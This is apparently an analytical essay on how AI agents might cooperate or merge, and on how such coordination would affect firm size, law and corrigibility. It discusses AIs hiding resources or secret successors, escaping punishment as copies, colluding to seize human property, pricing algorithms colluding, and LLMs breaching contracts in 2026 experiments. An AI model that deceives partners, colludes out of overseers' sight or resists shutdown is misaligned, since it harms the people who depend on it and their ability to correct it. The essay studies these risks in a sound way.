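A cheat cannot exploit FairBot, provided that the formal system proves only true statements. The two programs don't have to match, and can even be in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so in the machine example it gets 30 when it could have taken 40. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but cheats the unconditional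 cooperator.

These results assume unlimited time to search for proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) extended them to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized the theory in Lean, a system that checks each step by computer.

A program could also run its opponent's program to see what it does. Two programs that try this on each other never finish, because each simulation starts another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and every program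 above it copies that. Someone who cheats this program gets 40 in 5% of cases and 10 in the rest, an average of 11.5, far below the 30 from cooperating.

The method doesn't extend easily to larger groups. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) offers a more general version, but shows that programs of this kind cannot support all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

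AIs will often know only part of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities about which opponent it faces. With full information, the model matches Tennenholtz's, and with none it becomes the original game. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulation where successful programs become more common over time.

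A check on a promise doesn't always have to be very reliable. Suppose the well-digger's inspection catches a cheating program with probability t and never accuses an honest one. A cheat gets 10 if caught and 40 if not, an average of 40 − 30t. Honesty gets 30, so cheating is worse whenever t is above one-third. An inspection could therefore deter cheating even if it misses more than half of all cheats.

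### Mediators

Agents can also let a mediator act for them. In *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009), Monderer and Tennenholtz define a mediator as a reliable party that follows a published rule and acts for anyone who asks. It cannot force anyone to take part. For the two machine owners, the rule might be to exchange work if both delegate and, if only one does, to run that owner's machine for that owner's benefit.

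If Agent 2 delegates, Agent 1 gets 30 by delegating and at most 10 by acting alone. If Agent 2 acts alone and cheats, Agent 1 gets 10 either way, because the mediator also stops cooperating. If Agent 2 acts alone but naively digs no wells, the mediator plants trees on Agent 1's behalf, and Agent 1 gets 40. Delegating is never worse than acting alone, so both agents delegate and cooperate.

Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in larger groups, where several members may leave an agreement together. An agreement might punish any one deserter but collapse if three leave at once and cooperate among themselves. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that in many games, a mediator can support an agreement that no group of members could all gain by leaving. Researchers tested mediators on language models in 2026.

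Using a mediator amounts to partial fusion. The agents give up control over one decision but keep their assets and goals, and can act for themselves next time. If the mediator is badly designed, they lose only what was at stake in that decision. However, a mediator that only follows a fixed rule cannot handle situations the rule doesn't cover.

Fusion can be modeled in a similar way. In one forum proposal, each player sends the text of a program to a trusted construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct text. Players can transfer their resources to their machine, which then makes all their moves. In equilibrium, everyone submits the same text and transfers everything, and the machine cooperates if everyone has done so. The texts must again match exactly, but two existing AIs can easily agree on one text for a successor, even though their own programs are unlikely to be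 identical.

### What a promise has to cover

A checked promise can be completely reliable and still serve both agents badly if conditions change. Suppose the two agents' programs commit Agent 1's machine to digging wells for ten days and Agent 2's to planting trees. After five days, the weather changes the ground, and each machine becomes better suited to its owner's goal. Agent 1's machine can now plant 3 trees or dig 1 well a day, and Agent 2's can plant 1 tree or dig 3 wells. Programs that keep the promise add only 5 trees and 5 wells in the remaining five days, for a total of 20 of each. A fused agent that weighted the two goals equally would swap the machines' tasks and end with 30 of each.

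The agents could have included a clause for this if they had thought of it. They could also renegotiate, which is easy here because both gain equally from switching. Renegotiating would be harder if the switch helped only one of them, or if one had already made an investment that the other could exploit.

Each agent could instead make a much broader promise that covers every situation, committing to use its machine in whatever way best serves the weighted sum. This is close to Williamson's general clause, and AIs that can inspect each other might be able to enforce it. But to check such a promise, an agent must find out what its partner will try to achieve in situations that neither has foreseen. This is the same task as checking a successor's goals, except that the AI under inspection already exists. A promise broad enough to leave no gaps is therefore at least as hard to check as a successor,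 though a narrow promise that leaves some gaps is easier.

Readable programs could also reduce the gaps by ruling out renegotiation. Maskin and Tirole's schemes let agents leave the physical details for later, as long as renegotiation doesn't cancel the penalties for lying. Two AIs could show each other that their programs will refuse any second contract, which human parties would find much harder. But a program that refuses every new deal will also refuse a helpful one, such as switching the machines when the ground changes. The agents would have to write a rule that blocks only harmful renegotiation, or design a scheme that makes later changes unnecessary.

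### Is a new agent easier to check?

In the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code*, the person who posed the question wanted to know what would convince an AI that code sent by another AI is the code the sender runs and will still run tomorrow.

One participant answered that which program a partner runs is a physical fact, which an AI could learn like any other. It could connect measuring equipment to its partner's processor, copy the memory, and reconstruct the program from the copy. It could also run the claimed program in a sealed test environment and compare the results with its partner's behavior, but a dishonest AI can imitate an honest one for as long as it needs to.

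Detailed logs might prove that a partner is running the promised program, but not that it is running nothing else. One suggestion was to use up the rest of the partner's computing power. If the partner has 100 units and the promised program needs 60, the inspector could demand answers to easily checked puzzles that need the other 40. The partner would then have no computing power left for secret plans. This works only if the inspector knows the true total. A partner with hidden machines, or with a faster way to solve the puzzles, could answer them and still work on secret plans.

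Founders who build a new AI together avoid much of this, because they can see that nothing else is running on its hardware. Dai seems to be right to this extent. But founders also have to know what the program will do, and a complicated program's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its code is certain to be genuine. A new AI is easier to check in this respect only if the founders design it to be, with its goals written in a separate, readable part. Founders who combined two existing minds would lose most of this advantage.

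Critics in the discussion thought that a joint successor only moves the problem of trust. A founder could secretly build a second successor that serves only itself, or could fail to shut down after the handover. The other founder would need proof that neither had happened, which is as difficult as proving that a partner has no hidden computers. A defender replied that the original AIs wouldn't need to shut down, because the successor would be better at cooperating with both of them and would outcompete them. That is plausible if the founders kept few resources, but neither can see how much the other kept. Dai's claim therefore holds better for the successor than for the merger as a whole.

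Founders must also check a successor much more thoroughly than they would check most promises. An inspection that catches just over a third of cheats can protect the exchange of work between the two machines. But in the earlier example with a loss of 1,000, even a 5% chance of a bad successor cancelled the whole gain from merging. A contract needs equally reliable checks only when a single promise puts everything at risk, as when a country disarms after losing the die roll. AIs could avoid such contracts by trading in many small steps, though this would require more transactions.

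### Doubts about merging minds

Several people in the 2019 discussion doubted that AIs could merge in the way Dai described. One objection was that an AI may have no explicit utility function. If it is a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, its goals may be stored in those numbers in a form nobody can write down.

Dai replied that nobody has to write the goals down. The AIs could find the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. They would probably still have to look inside each other's networks to agree on the weights. If some AIs' goals were too entangled with everything else to separate, Dai expected AIs with separable goals to outcompete them by merging and gaining the benefits of coordination.

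This last step assumes that an AI with separable goals can be almost as capable as one without them. If separation reduced an AI's output by 20% and merging added only 10%, the entangled AIs would still produce more. The weighted average also assumes that each network assigns sensible values to unfamiliar outcomes. A powerful successor will search for the highest-scoring outcome, and may find one that a network has rated very highly by mistake.

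Another commenter questioned whether AIs would show each other their real code. An AI might choose what to reveal according to the reaction it wants, and one that trusted everything it saw would be easy to exploit. Dai's answer, joint construction, addresses this problem for the successor but not for the private facts each founder brings to the negotiations, such as its strength.

Another concern was that a program that can copy itself anywhere might break an agreement and escape punishment, whereas human bodies make it difficult to hide from a government or act anonymously. Dai responded with a more general argument that AI designers can explore a much wider range of minds than evolution has produced, that some of those minds must be far better at coordinating than humans, and that designers will look for them because coordination is a competitive advantage.

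The argument gives a reason to expect progress but leaves open how anyone would punish a copy. Fusion relies less on punishment than trade does, since a founder that has handed over its assets has few ways to cheat. An escaped copy with no resources is a small threat, but one with a hidden reserve or secret access to the successor's systems is much larger, and the other founder may never know it exists.

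Hanson found the claim that AIs would be vastly better at coordination implausible on its face, and had argued elsewhere that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai asked what other obstacles there were, since most real-world difficulty in coordinating seemed to come from differences in values. One such obstacle is Marschak and Radner's problem of how a team with shared goals should divide information and decisions.

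### Bargaining with hidden information

Agents that want to cooperate have to agree on a deal (bargaining) and then make sure everyone keeps it (enforcement). Program equilibrium, mediators and fusion all address enforcement. In the 2019 discussion, one participant thought bargaining was a major obstacle to human cooperation. Dai thought enforcement was usually a bigger one, as in large companies, where everyone might gain if all stopped shirking and fighting over territory, but nobody can enforce such a deal. The other participant replied with the examples of two children fighting over a toy and a married couple arguing about the dishes.

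Dai suggested that AIs might bargain more easily if they could see their own utility functions and enter them into a formal rule for dividing the gains. But an AI could enter a false utility function. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that the possibility of lying can prevent trades that would benefit both sides, even when enforcement is perfect.

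Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a seller with one object and a possible buyer, each of whom knows what the object is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to the other. They proved that no bargaining rules can guarantee a trade every time the buyer values the object more, if the two values are independent and could fall anywhere in overlapping ranges, either side can walk away, and no outsider adds money.

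Suppose, for example, that the object is worth 0.2 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer. The seller wants to exaggerate its value and the buyer wants to understate its own. Both would report honestly if the buyer paid the seller's reported value and the seller received the buyer's, because neither could then change its own price. But the buyer would pay 0.2 and the seller would receive 0.7, so someone else would have to provide the missing 0.5. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average shortfall is 1/6, which is also the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rules can achieve efficient trade with a smaller subsidy.

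Without a subsidy, the best the two can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at v asks for two-thirds of v plus 1/4, and a buyer who values it at v offers two-thirds of v plus 1/12. If it is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.58, the buyer offers 0.55, and they miss a gain of 0.2. Across all possible values, they miss 7 out of 16 worthwhile trades, but most of these would bring only small gains, so the loss is about 16% of the total possible gain.

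The same problem can block a merger. Suppose two AIs would produce 100 together, and each privately knows what it would get alone, which could be anything from 0 to 100. If influence over the successor works like money, the first AI is like a seller giving up its independence, and the second can offer at most 100 minus what the second would get alone. Even under the best rules, they will merge only if doing so adds at least 25. Two AIs that would get 40 and 45 alone would gain 15 by merging, but they stay apart because each has a reason to overstate its strength. A perfect method for checking the successor would not help, since they never agree on what to build.

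Hidden information does no harm if the gains are large enough. If each AI could get between 20 and 45 alone, an equal split of 100 always satisfies both, and neither has to reveal anything. Hidden information is also harmless if only one AI has a secret. If everyone knows that the second AI would get 45 alone, it can offer the first the remaining 55, and the first will accept whenever merging is worthwhile. AIs that can prove their strength to each other would therefore find both trade and fusion easier.

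Companies can pay for a merger in shares instead of cash, so the price depends on how well the merged firm does. Brusco, Lopomo and colleagues (2007), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied such deals between firms with private information about their own value and the benefits of merging. They worked out exactly when the right mergers can take place if payments can depend on the new firm's value. A weight in a successor's utility function is similar to a share, since its value depends on what the successor achieves.

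The timing of the agreement matters too. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had found rules that produce honest reports and efficient trade without a subsidy, but a trader who already knows its value may expect to lose under them. Two agents could both accept these rules before learning their values, if the contract prevented them from leaving afterwards. Fusion has the same effect. Once two agents have become one, neither can hide what a later exchange would be worth to it, so one negotiation replaces many. Neither the contract nor fusion helps two AIs that already know how strong they are when they first meet.

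## 2019 to 2026: Predictions of consolidation and of dispersal

If AI makes promises easier to check and deals easier to negotiate, it helps agents that trade as well as agents that merge. Since 2019, some forecasters have expected AI to gather economic activity into a few very large organisations, or eventually into a single agent, while others have expected it to break up organisations into many small ones that trade constantly.

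### Why organisations might grow

Dai's first 2019 post relied on AIs that combine their utility functions. The second, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (June 2019), described a route to consolidation that doesn't require this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. In Dai's example, every worker in a company is an AGI that wants only what the chief executive wants. None of them shirks, hides information or fights for promotion, so nobody has to watch them. Dai expected this to remove almost all the coordination costs that come from differing values. In human companies, those costs grow faster than the number of people.

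Companies already have reasons to grow, such as spreading fixed costs over more output. Dai also mentioned the waste when one monopoly buys from another. Suppose a mine is the only source of an ore, a smelter is the only maker of the metal, and neither has other costs. At a price of P, customers buy 12 − P tons of metal. The mine does best to charge 6 for the ore in each ton, and the smelter then charges 9 and sells 3 tons. The mine earns 18 and the smelter 9. A single owner would charge 6, sell 6 tons and earn 36, and customers would gain from the lower price. The two companies could get the same result by contract if the smelter paid a fixed fee and received the ore at cost, but they would have to agree on the fee.

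In human companies, agency costs eventually outweigh such gains. If loyal AIs removed those costs, Dai saw no reason, based on output alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. Some countries might foresee this, nationalise their productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader. They could then outcompete countries that refused.

Most people dislike work, but Hadfield and Koh point out that designers could in principle give AI agents goals that leave them no reason to shirk. An agent's work also produces data that can improve the agent, and the firm can copy the improvement to all its other agents, which it can't do with a human employee's experience.

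But this assumes that the agents are loyal. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing an incomplete contract, because the designer cannot specify everything that matters and so cannot be sure what the AI is trying to achieve. They describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If nobody can reliably tell a sound machine from a mutant that makes too many copies of itself, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. Copies may also share their mistakes. A hundred copies of one AI might all order the wrong part at the same time, whereas a hundred human buyers will usually make different mistakes.

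Loyalty also doesn't solve Hayek's problem of local knowledge, such as what the customers of one café like to eat. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this problem when AI can record such knowledge and send it anywhere. They use the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore to model a headquarters and two local managers.

Suppose an extra hour that a café manager spends studying local tastes adds 60 to what she and headquarters can earn together from her café. In the model, her reward includes one-sixth of whatever the hour adds to their joint earnings and half of whatever it would add if she worked alone. (It also includes a share of what all three parties earn together, which is the same whoever owns the café.)

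- If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the 60 by a factor λ of at least 1. The manager has no café to run alone, so her reward is 10λ.
- If she owns her café, she and headquarters earn the plain 60, and alone she could get a fraction α of it. Her reward is 10 + 30α.

Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make the effort if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. With λ = 1.5 and α = 0.1, she gets 15 under central ownership and 13 when she is the owner. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds.

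Now suppose that only the other manager knows how to run the other café. Headquarters cannot coordinate the two without that manager, so λ no longer raises the first manager's reward. She now gets 10 under central ownership instead of 15, so she should own her café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to reverse this by turning what managers know into records that headquarters can own, as Walmart can already do with detailed sales data. AI could also process far more of this information than any human planner. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that centralisation may discourage people from building skills, because a manager who expects the company to copy what she learns has less reason to learn it.

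Some models suggest that consolidation could happen suddenly. Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, set out to explain the growth of internet conglomerates. In their model, firms own scarce capabilities that make them competitive in various markets. Firms can merge, split, or acquire capabilities that nobody owns yet. As more markets come to value the same capabilities, the limits on the size of the largest firm jump. Hadfield and Koh think AI could cause such a jump by making skills useful across many industries and making it cheaper for one firm to maintain them all.

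A standard result about random networks is that the largest connected group can grow abruptly as links are added gradually. Suppose 1,000 markets are linked at random, where a link means that the same capability is useful in both markets. The largest connected group has about ten markets when they average half a link each, and nearly 600 when they average one and a half.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds another threshold in a model of firms run by machines. Below it, the cost per unit eventually rises without limit as a firm grows, which limits the firm's size. Above it, a large firm's total cost grows more slowly than its output, and production becomes concentrated if the market is large enough. For example, if cost grew as output to the power of 0.9, one firm could make 100 units at a cost of about 63, while two firms making 50 each would spend about 68 in total. Finding out whether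 machine-run firms will cross the threshold would require measuring real firms.

### Why organisations might shrink

Agents that search, negotiate and monitor cheaply also make it easier to buy from strangers. Shahidi and colleagues expect large shifts in what companies make themselves and what they buy, but leave open the overall effect on welfare. They think people will adopt agents first for tasks where preferences are easy to describe. For example, someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about schools, noise, light and many other things.

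In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, the policy researcher Seb Krier imagines a world where everyone has such an agent. A family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel lorries to use their street, and each lorry's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents can form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. Homeowners could each privately tell a bargaining club the least they would accept, and the club would then make the developer one offer, to prevent any one homeowner from blocking a building project by demanding a huge sum. Krier sees such bargaining as an alternative to central control.

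Krier also doubts that one AGI would do all economically valuable work, because running a very general model for every small task is expensive. If a general model costs $1 per invoice and a small specialised one costs 2 cents, a company with a million invoices saves $980,000 by using the small one. Krier expects developers to compress general models into many specialised agents, although many of these agents may derive from the same few models.

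*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* responds to Krier's emphasis on markets and social organisation by asking why AGIs would stay separate enough to need trade. People trade partly because they cannot copy skills from one brain to another. An AI that learns contract law could send the relevant part of its network to another AI. The leading general models also already outperform specialised ones at nearly every task. On this view, markets work around human limitations that AGI wouldn't share.

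Commenters on the essay replied that AIs might still differ in what they know. An AI that has worked at one company for years would know secrets that the company would not want other copies to have. If AIs keep learning by changing their own networks, a skill learned by one may no longer fit into another. An AI that accepts part of an unfamiliar AI's network also risks importing a fault or a trap. The author answered that most jobs need little special context, since people usually become competent within three years. This seems plausible for general skills, but it doesn't address secrets. Two copies of the same model that work for rival companies could have identical abilities and still need a contract.

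Klein and Wieczorek (2026) offer a more formal argument for smaller firms in *The Headless Firm*. If every software service needs its own connection to every other, 20 services need 190 connections and 100 services need 4,950. If each service instead connects once to a shared standard, or protocol, 100 services need only 100 connections. A company could then combine many small outside specialists while keeping the work of connecting them manageable. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds such infrastructure, so they have a commercial interest in the forecast.

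They also argue that fast-changing knowledge favours outside specialists. If keeping up with tax law costs $100,000 a year, a company doing this alone pays all of it, while a specialist with 50 clients can charge each $2,000 plus a margin. But a conglomerate with 50 divisions could spread the cost the same way.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use almost the same count of connections to argue for centralisation, since a headquarters that deals with each manager also replaces a web of direct links with one link per manager. Either a boss or an open standard can be the hub that saves these links, but a boss can also decide what the managers do, while a standard leaves them independent.

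Klein and Wieczorek accept that their forecast holds only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of specialists involved, and if the standard stays open. The first condition is unlikely to hold if every pair of specialists might interact badly and needs its own check. Control becomes centralised again if the standard's owner becomes a gatekeeper, or if one company has to take on liability for everyone's mistakes. They expect smaller firms mainly where knowledge changes fast, switching systems is cheap and common standards are feasible, and they acknowledge that other industries may consolidate.

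Even an open standard may leave one company with great power. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) considers specialist AI firms that give up their own apps and let a general-purpose agent call on their services. The agent's owner can recommend a competitor, build its own version or change the rules. In 2023 OpenAI let outside companies such as Wolfram offer plugins, but it later withdrew the scheme. Production might therefore spread across thousands of small firms that all reach their customers through a single large firm.

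### Which costs fall faster

Under Coase's rule, a firm grows until the next activity costs as much inside as outside, so AI's effect on firm size depends on how far each cost falls. Suppose a business needs 100 activities, and each one it buys from outside costs $10 in searching, negotiating and checking. Managing the first activity in-house costs 50 cents, the second $1, the third $1.50, and so on, because each addition stretches the managers' attention further.

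| Case | Market cost per activity | Rise in internal cost with each activity | Activities in-house | Total coordination cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 | $0.50 | 20 | $905 |
| Market cost halves | $5 | $0.50 | 10 | $478 |
| Internal cost halves | $10 | $0.25 | 40 | $805 |
| Both fall by 90% | $1 | $0.05 | 20 | $91 |
| Market cost falls by 90%, internal by 50% | $1 | $0.25 | 4 | $99 |
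| Market cost falls by 50%, internal by 90% | $5 | $0.05 | 100 | $253 |

The size of the firm depends only on the ratio between the cost of contracting and the cost of managing work internally. If both fall by 90%, the firm stays the same size. Evidence that agents negotiate well therefore does not by itself support dispersal, nor does evidence that they make loyal employees support consolidation. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that AI also automates monitoring and reporting inside firms, which would favour larger ones.

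The costs of buying and of managing may also fall at different times. Buying could become cheaper first, because agents can compare prices without being trusted much, while managing thousands of agents without human supervision requires much more confidence in their loyalty. Firms might then shrink for some years and grow later, so each forecast would look right for a while.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

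People use "consolidation" for at least four different outcomes, which need different arguments.

| Outcome | What the AIs have in common | What can still divide them | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused values | One agreed goal and one pool of assets | Differences in information | *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* |
| Many copies of one model | Training and skills | Owners, instructions and secrets | *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* |
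| Many agents under one owner | A person or company that directs them | Skills, information and imperfect loyalty | *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*; Brynjolfsson and Hitzig |
| Mergers among AI companies | Shareholders and managers | The goals of the models and their users | The fixed cost of training |

One model could run on a million computers for a million customers. If one copy bargains for a landlord and another for the tenant, they have the same skills but opposite aims, so they need a lease as much as two humans would. Conversely, a single owner could use hundreds of different models from competing developers.

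The argument for mergers among AI companies comes from ordinary business economics. Shahidi and colleagues note that training the large general models behind most agents has high fixed costs, while the cost of running agents depends mostly on use. Two companies that each spend $10 billion on training could save up to $10 billion by merging and training one model. This doesn't require any AI to be loyal or to change its goals. The merger would leave the companies' existing models unchanged, just as General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body left the six Fisher brothers with their own interests.

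Dai's argument about loyal workers supports common control, in which an owner imposes their values on every agent. It doesn't show that different owners would agree to a compromise. If two such companies wanted to combine, their owners would still have to bargain over who controls the result. The case for fusion depends on Dai's other argument, that agents with different goals can verify a joint successor and would gain by handing it everything.

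Bigger firms do not necessarily harm their customers. Hadfield and Koh point out that a large firm may operate in many markets without dominating any of them. Conversely, separately owned agents can act like a monopoly without merging. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

### Off switches as an obstacle to fusion

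Many AI safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they let people shut them down or change how they work. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way.

Suppose Alice can shut down one AI, nobody can shut down another, and the two consider merging their assets into a joint successor. If Alice could shut down the successor, she could threaten to do so unless it gave more weight to her AI's goals. Her switch would work like a residual control right that she could use for hold-up, so the second AI would reject the merger. If nobody could shut down the successor, Alice's AI would reject the merger, because a corrigible AI shouldn't help move her resources beyond her control.

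The problem is milder if Alice controls one AI and Bob the other. They could each have a switch that stops the successor, but then each could threaten to use it to extract concessions from the other. They could instead require both to agree before it stops, but then Bob could refuse if it began to harm only Alice. They might accept one of these risks, as business partners do, but the merger would depend on a bargain between two people, with the delays and hidden information this involves.

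Dai worried that if merging gave AIs a large advantage, a safety method that prevented it would leave the safer AIs unable to compete. Developers who wanted safe AIs to remain competitive would therefore have to preserve the AIs' ability to coordinate as well as their other skills.

The disadvantage to AIs that can't merge is only as large as the gap between fusion and the best alternative. In the earlier example, contracts cost a pair of AIs 3 per period and a merged agent cost 0.5, so a pair that couldn't merge would lose 2.5 per period. If contracts cost 1, the pair would lose 0.5. Corrigible AIs could also work together in large numbers under one person, as in Dai's second post, without merging their goals.

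But an off switch can make contracts less reliable too. An AI may prove that its program will keep a promise, but Alice can rewrite the program the next day. Its partner would also need a promise from Alice, enforced by a court or a deposit. Human oversight thus brings back some of the transaction costs that readable programs were supposed to remove. Anyone who fears a singleton may accept these costs, since the switch also makes a permanent merger harder.

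### Shared law or shared values

Hanson has long argued that people should worry less about the values of future AIs and more about sharing a law with them. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares planning for a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell and mainly needs neighbours who respect property. How those neighbours would answer a survey about their values hardly matters. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, even a modest human income could buy a comfortable life in a very rich world. *Seek Peace, Not Values* makes a similar case, noting that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

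Dai replied that AIs which merge their utility functions would not need law among themselves. Suppose an AI could gain 100 by seizing a retired person's land, but would lose 500 in trade with other AIs because the theft would weaken property law. It therefore leaves the land alone. If all the AIs then merge, they no longer need property law to trade with one another, so they could take the land without losing the 500. In Dai's view, preserving today's legal institutions would not help if AIs are likely to be able to merge.

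*Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers when an AI would find it worthwhile to take people's property. At first glance, it would do so whenever the property is worth more to it, after subtracting the cost of stealing, than anything the owner might produce. Its author initially thought that laws would protect people only while AI was about as weak as humans, but later became somewhat more sympathetic to Hanson's position.

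Dai's objection applies fully only if the AIs merge into one. If they form several groups, they will still need rules between them, but those rules may not cover anyone else. Two empires can honour a treaty with each other while dividing a third country between them. Hanson's proposal is therefore most promising if AIs remain numerous, need the same law that protects people, and can't easily write a separate law for themselves. A commenter on Hanson's post added that such a law would also have to prevent any one group from gaining too much power.

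### Same goals, poor coordination

Two rescue robots can illustrate Hanson's point that agents with identical values may still coordinate badly. The robots share the same values and want two valleys searched before dark, but they cannot communicate to decide which robot searches which valley. If each picks a valley at random, they will both search the same one half the time. If they are exact copies that follow the same fixed rule in the same situation, they will always search the same one.

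A participant in the 2019 discussion said that agents also need to know that their values match and that the others are willing to cooperate. The robots' problem partly supports Dai's reply that differing values are the main obstacle, since numbering the robots and sending the odd ones north would solve it. A rule like this would not help if each robot wanted the other to do the climbing.

Real tasks can be harder to divide, though. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that in a study called CooperBench, two AI models writing code together did worse than one working alone. This is evidence that a company can't simply add more copies and expect them to coordinate. But the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and developers have good reason to train later ones to work together. The result is also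 weak evidence about fusion, which would replace the two agents with one.

### Gradual and visible change

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, accepts that AIs may eventually coordinate much better than people do, but expects this ability to improve gradually. Power would then concentrate step by step, and people would notice the harm before it became extreme and could pull back. Barnett also expects people to hand over control to AIs when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so humans would not face perfectly coordinated AIs while still in charge. In the meantime, law and trade would remain useful even to powerful agents, because they usually lose less by working within the law than by fighting.

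Gradual improvement can still end with AIs that act as one agent, but this doesn't contradict Barnett's claim, which is about how much warning people would get. A more serious difficulty is that a gradual change can have a sudden effect, as in the models of firm size. If merging would save two AIs 50 and the cost of building and checking a successor falls steadily from 60 to 40 over ten years, they will stay separate for five years and then merge. Most pairs of AIs would merge at about the same time if they faced similar costs, but if their costs varied widely, the first mergers would come years before the last and provide the warning that Barnett expects.

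People might also miss the change, because regulators can see when two companies merge but may not notice when separately owned agents start to act together. The pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger if AIs have to register their agreements or leave records that people can inspect.

Even if humans never face perfectly coordinated AIs while in charge, they might depend on such AIs after handing over control, like the retired person in Hanson's example. To be safe then, they would need protections that keep working as the AIs get better at coordinating.

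### What would favour each forecast

Headcount will be a poor measure of consolidation. A company that cuts its staff from 1,000 to 100 while taking over five activities it used to buy has grown in Coase's sense. Rising market shares are also ambiguous, since industries were becoming more concentrated before AI agents existed. Comparing similar companies before and after they adopt agents would be more informative. Bringing more activities in-house would support the prediction of consolidation, while buying more from independent suppliers would support the prediction of dispersal.

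If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's explanation is right, headquarters should take decisions away from local managers mainly where AI has captured what those managers know. If the managers keep their authority even though headquarters has complete records, they must be keeping it for some reason other than their local knowledge.

Klein and Wieczorek make two testable predictions. In a mature market for agents, adding one more supplier should cost about the same however many there already are. The total coordination cost per task should also stay stable as the market grows. If the tenth supplier costs $2,000 to connect and the thousandth costs $50,000, their argument fails. But confirming both predictions wouldn't prove that firms will shrink, because one huge company might connect its own agents just as cheaply. To decide between the forecasts of consolidation and dispersal, researchers would have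 to compare the full cost of the same task done by in-house and outside agents, including checks and liability, over several generations of AI.

Krier's forecast would gain support if small specialised models did a growing share of paid work because they were cheaper. If companies kept replacing specialised models with copies of a few general ones, *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* would look more accurate about skills, though not necessarily about goals or ownership.

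None of these measurements would detect fusion. Fusion would require AIs with different owners and goals to build a successor together, transfer their assets to it, and give up the power to take them back. A joint agent that either owner could still dismiss would be a mediator rather than a case of fusion.

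## 2026: Experiments on whether contracts hold between AI agents

The forecasts of consolidation and dispersal both depend on how well separately owned agents can make and keep deals. In 2026, four research teams tested this by putting large language models (LLMs), the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, on different sides of a deal. Fusion can only do better than contracts where contracts lose something, and the experiments measured some of those losses, though none of the teams set out to study fusion.

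### Promises that nobody enforces

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with games that have no contracts. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In a second game, three players contribute to a common pot, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally. A third game involves trusting someone with an investment, and in a fourth, two sellers undercut each other's prices. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned step by step before answering. They played in every combination, and each was told to maximise its own points.

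All the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the game with the common pot, where it kept its money about 80% of the time. The average payoff was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

A written contract might make a difference even without a court, if agents tend to keep their agreements. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested this with a simulation called ContractSim, in which a caterer supplies pizza, pasta and soup to a customer over eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer cooks and delivers in even weeks. To test how models keep contracts separately from how they negotiate them, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a scripted partner that kept to the contract until the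 model broke it.

| Model | Broke the contract first as customer | Broke the contract first as caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

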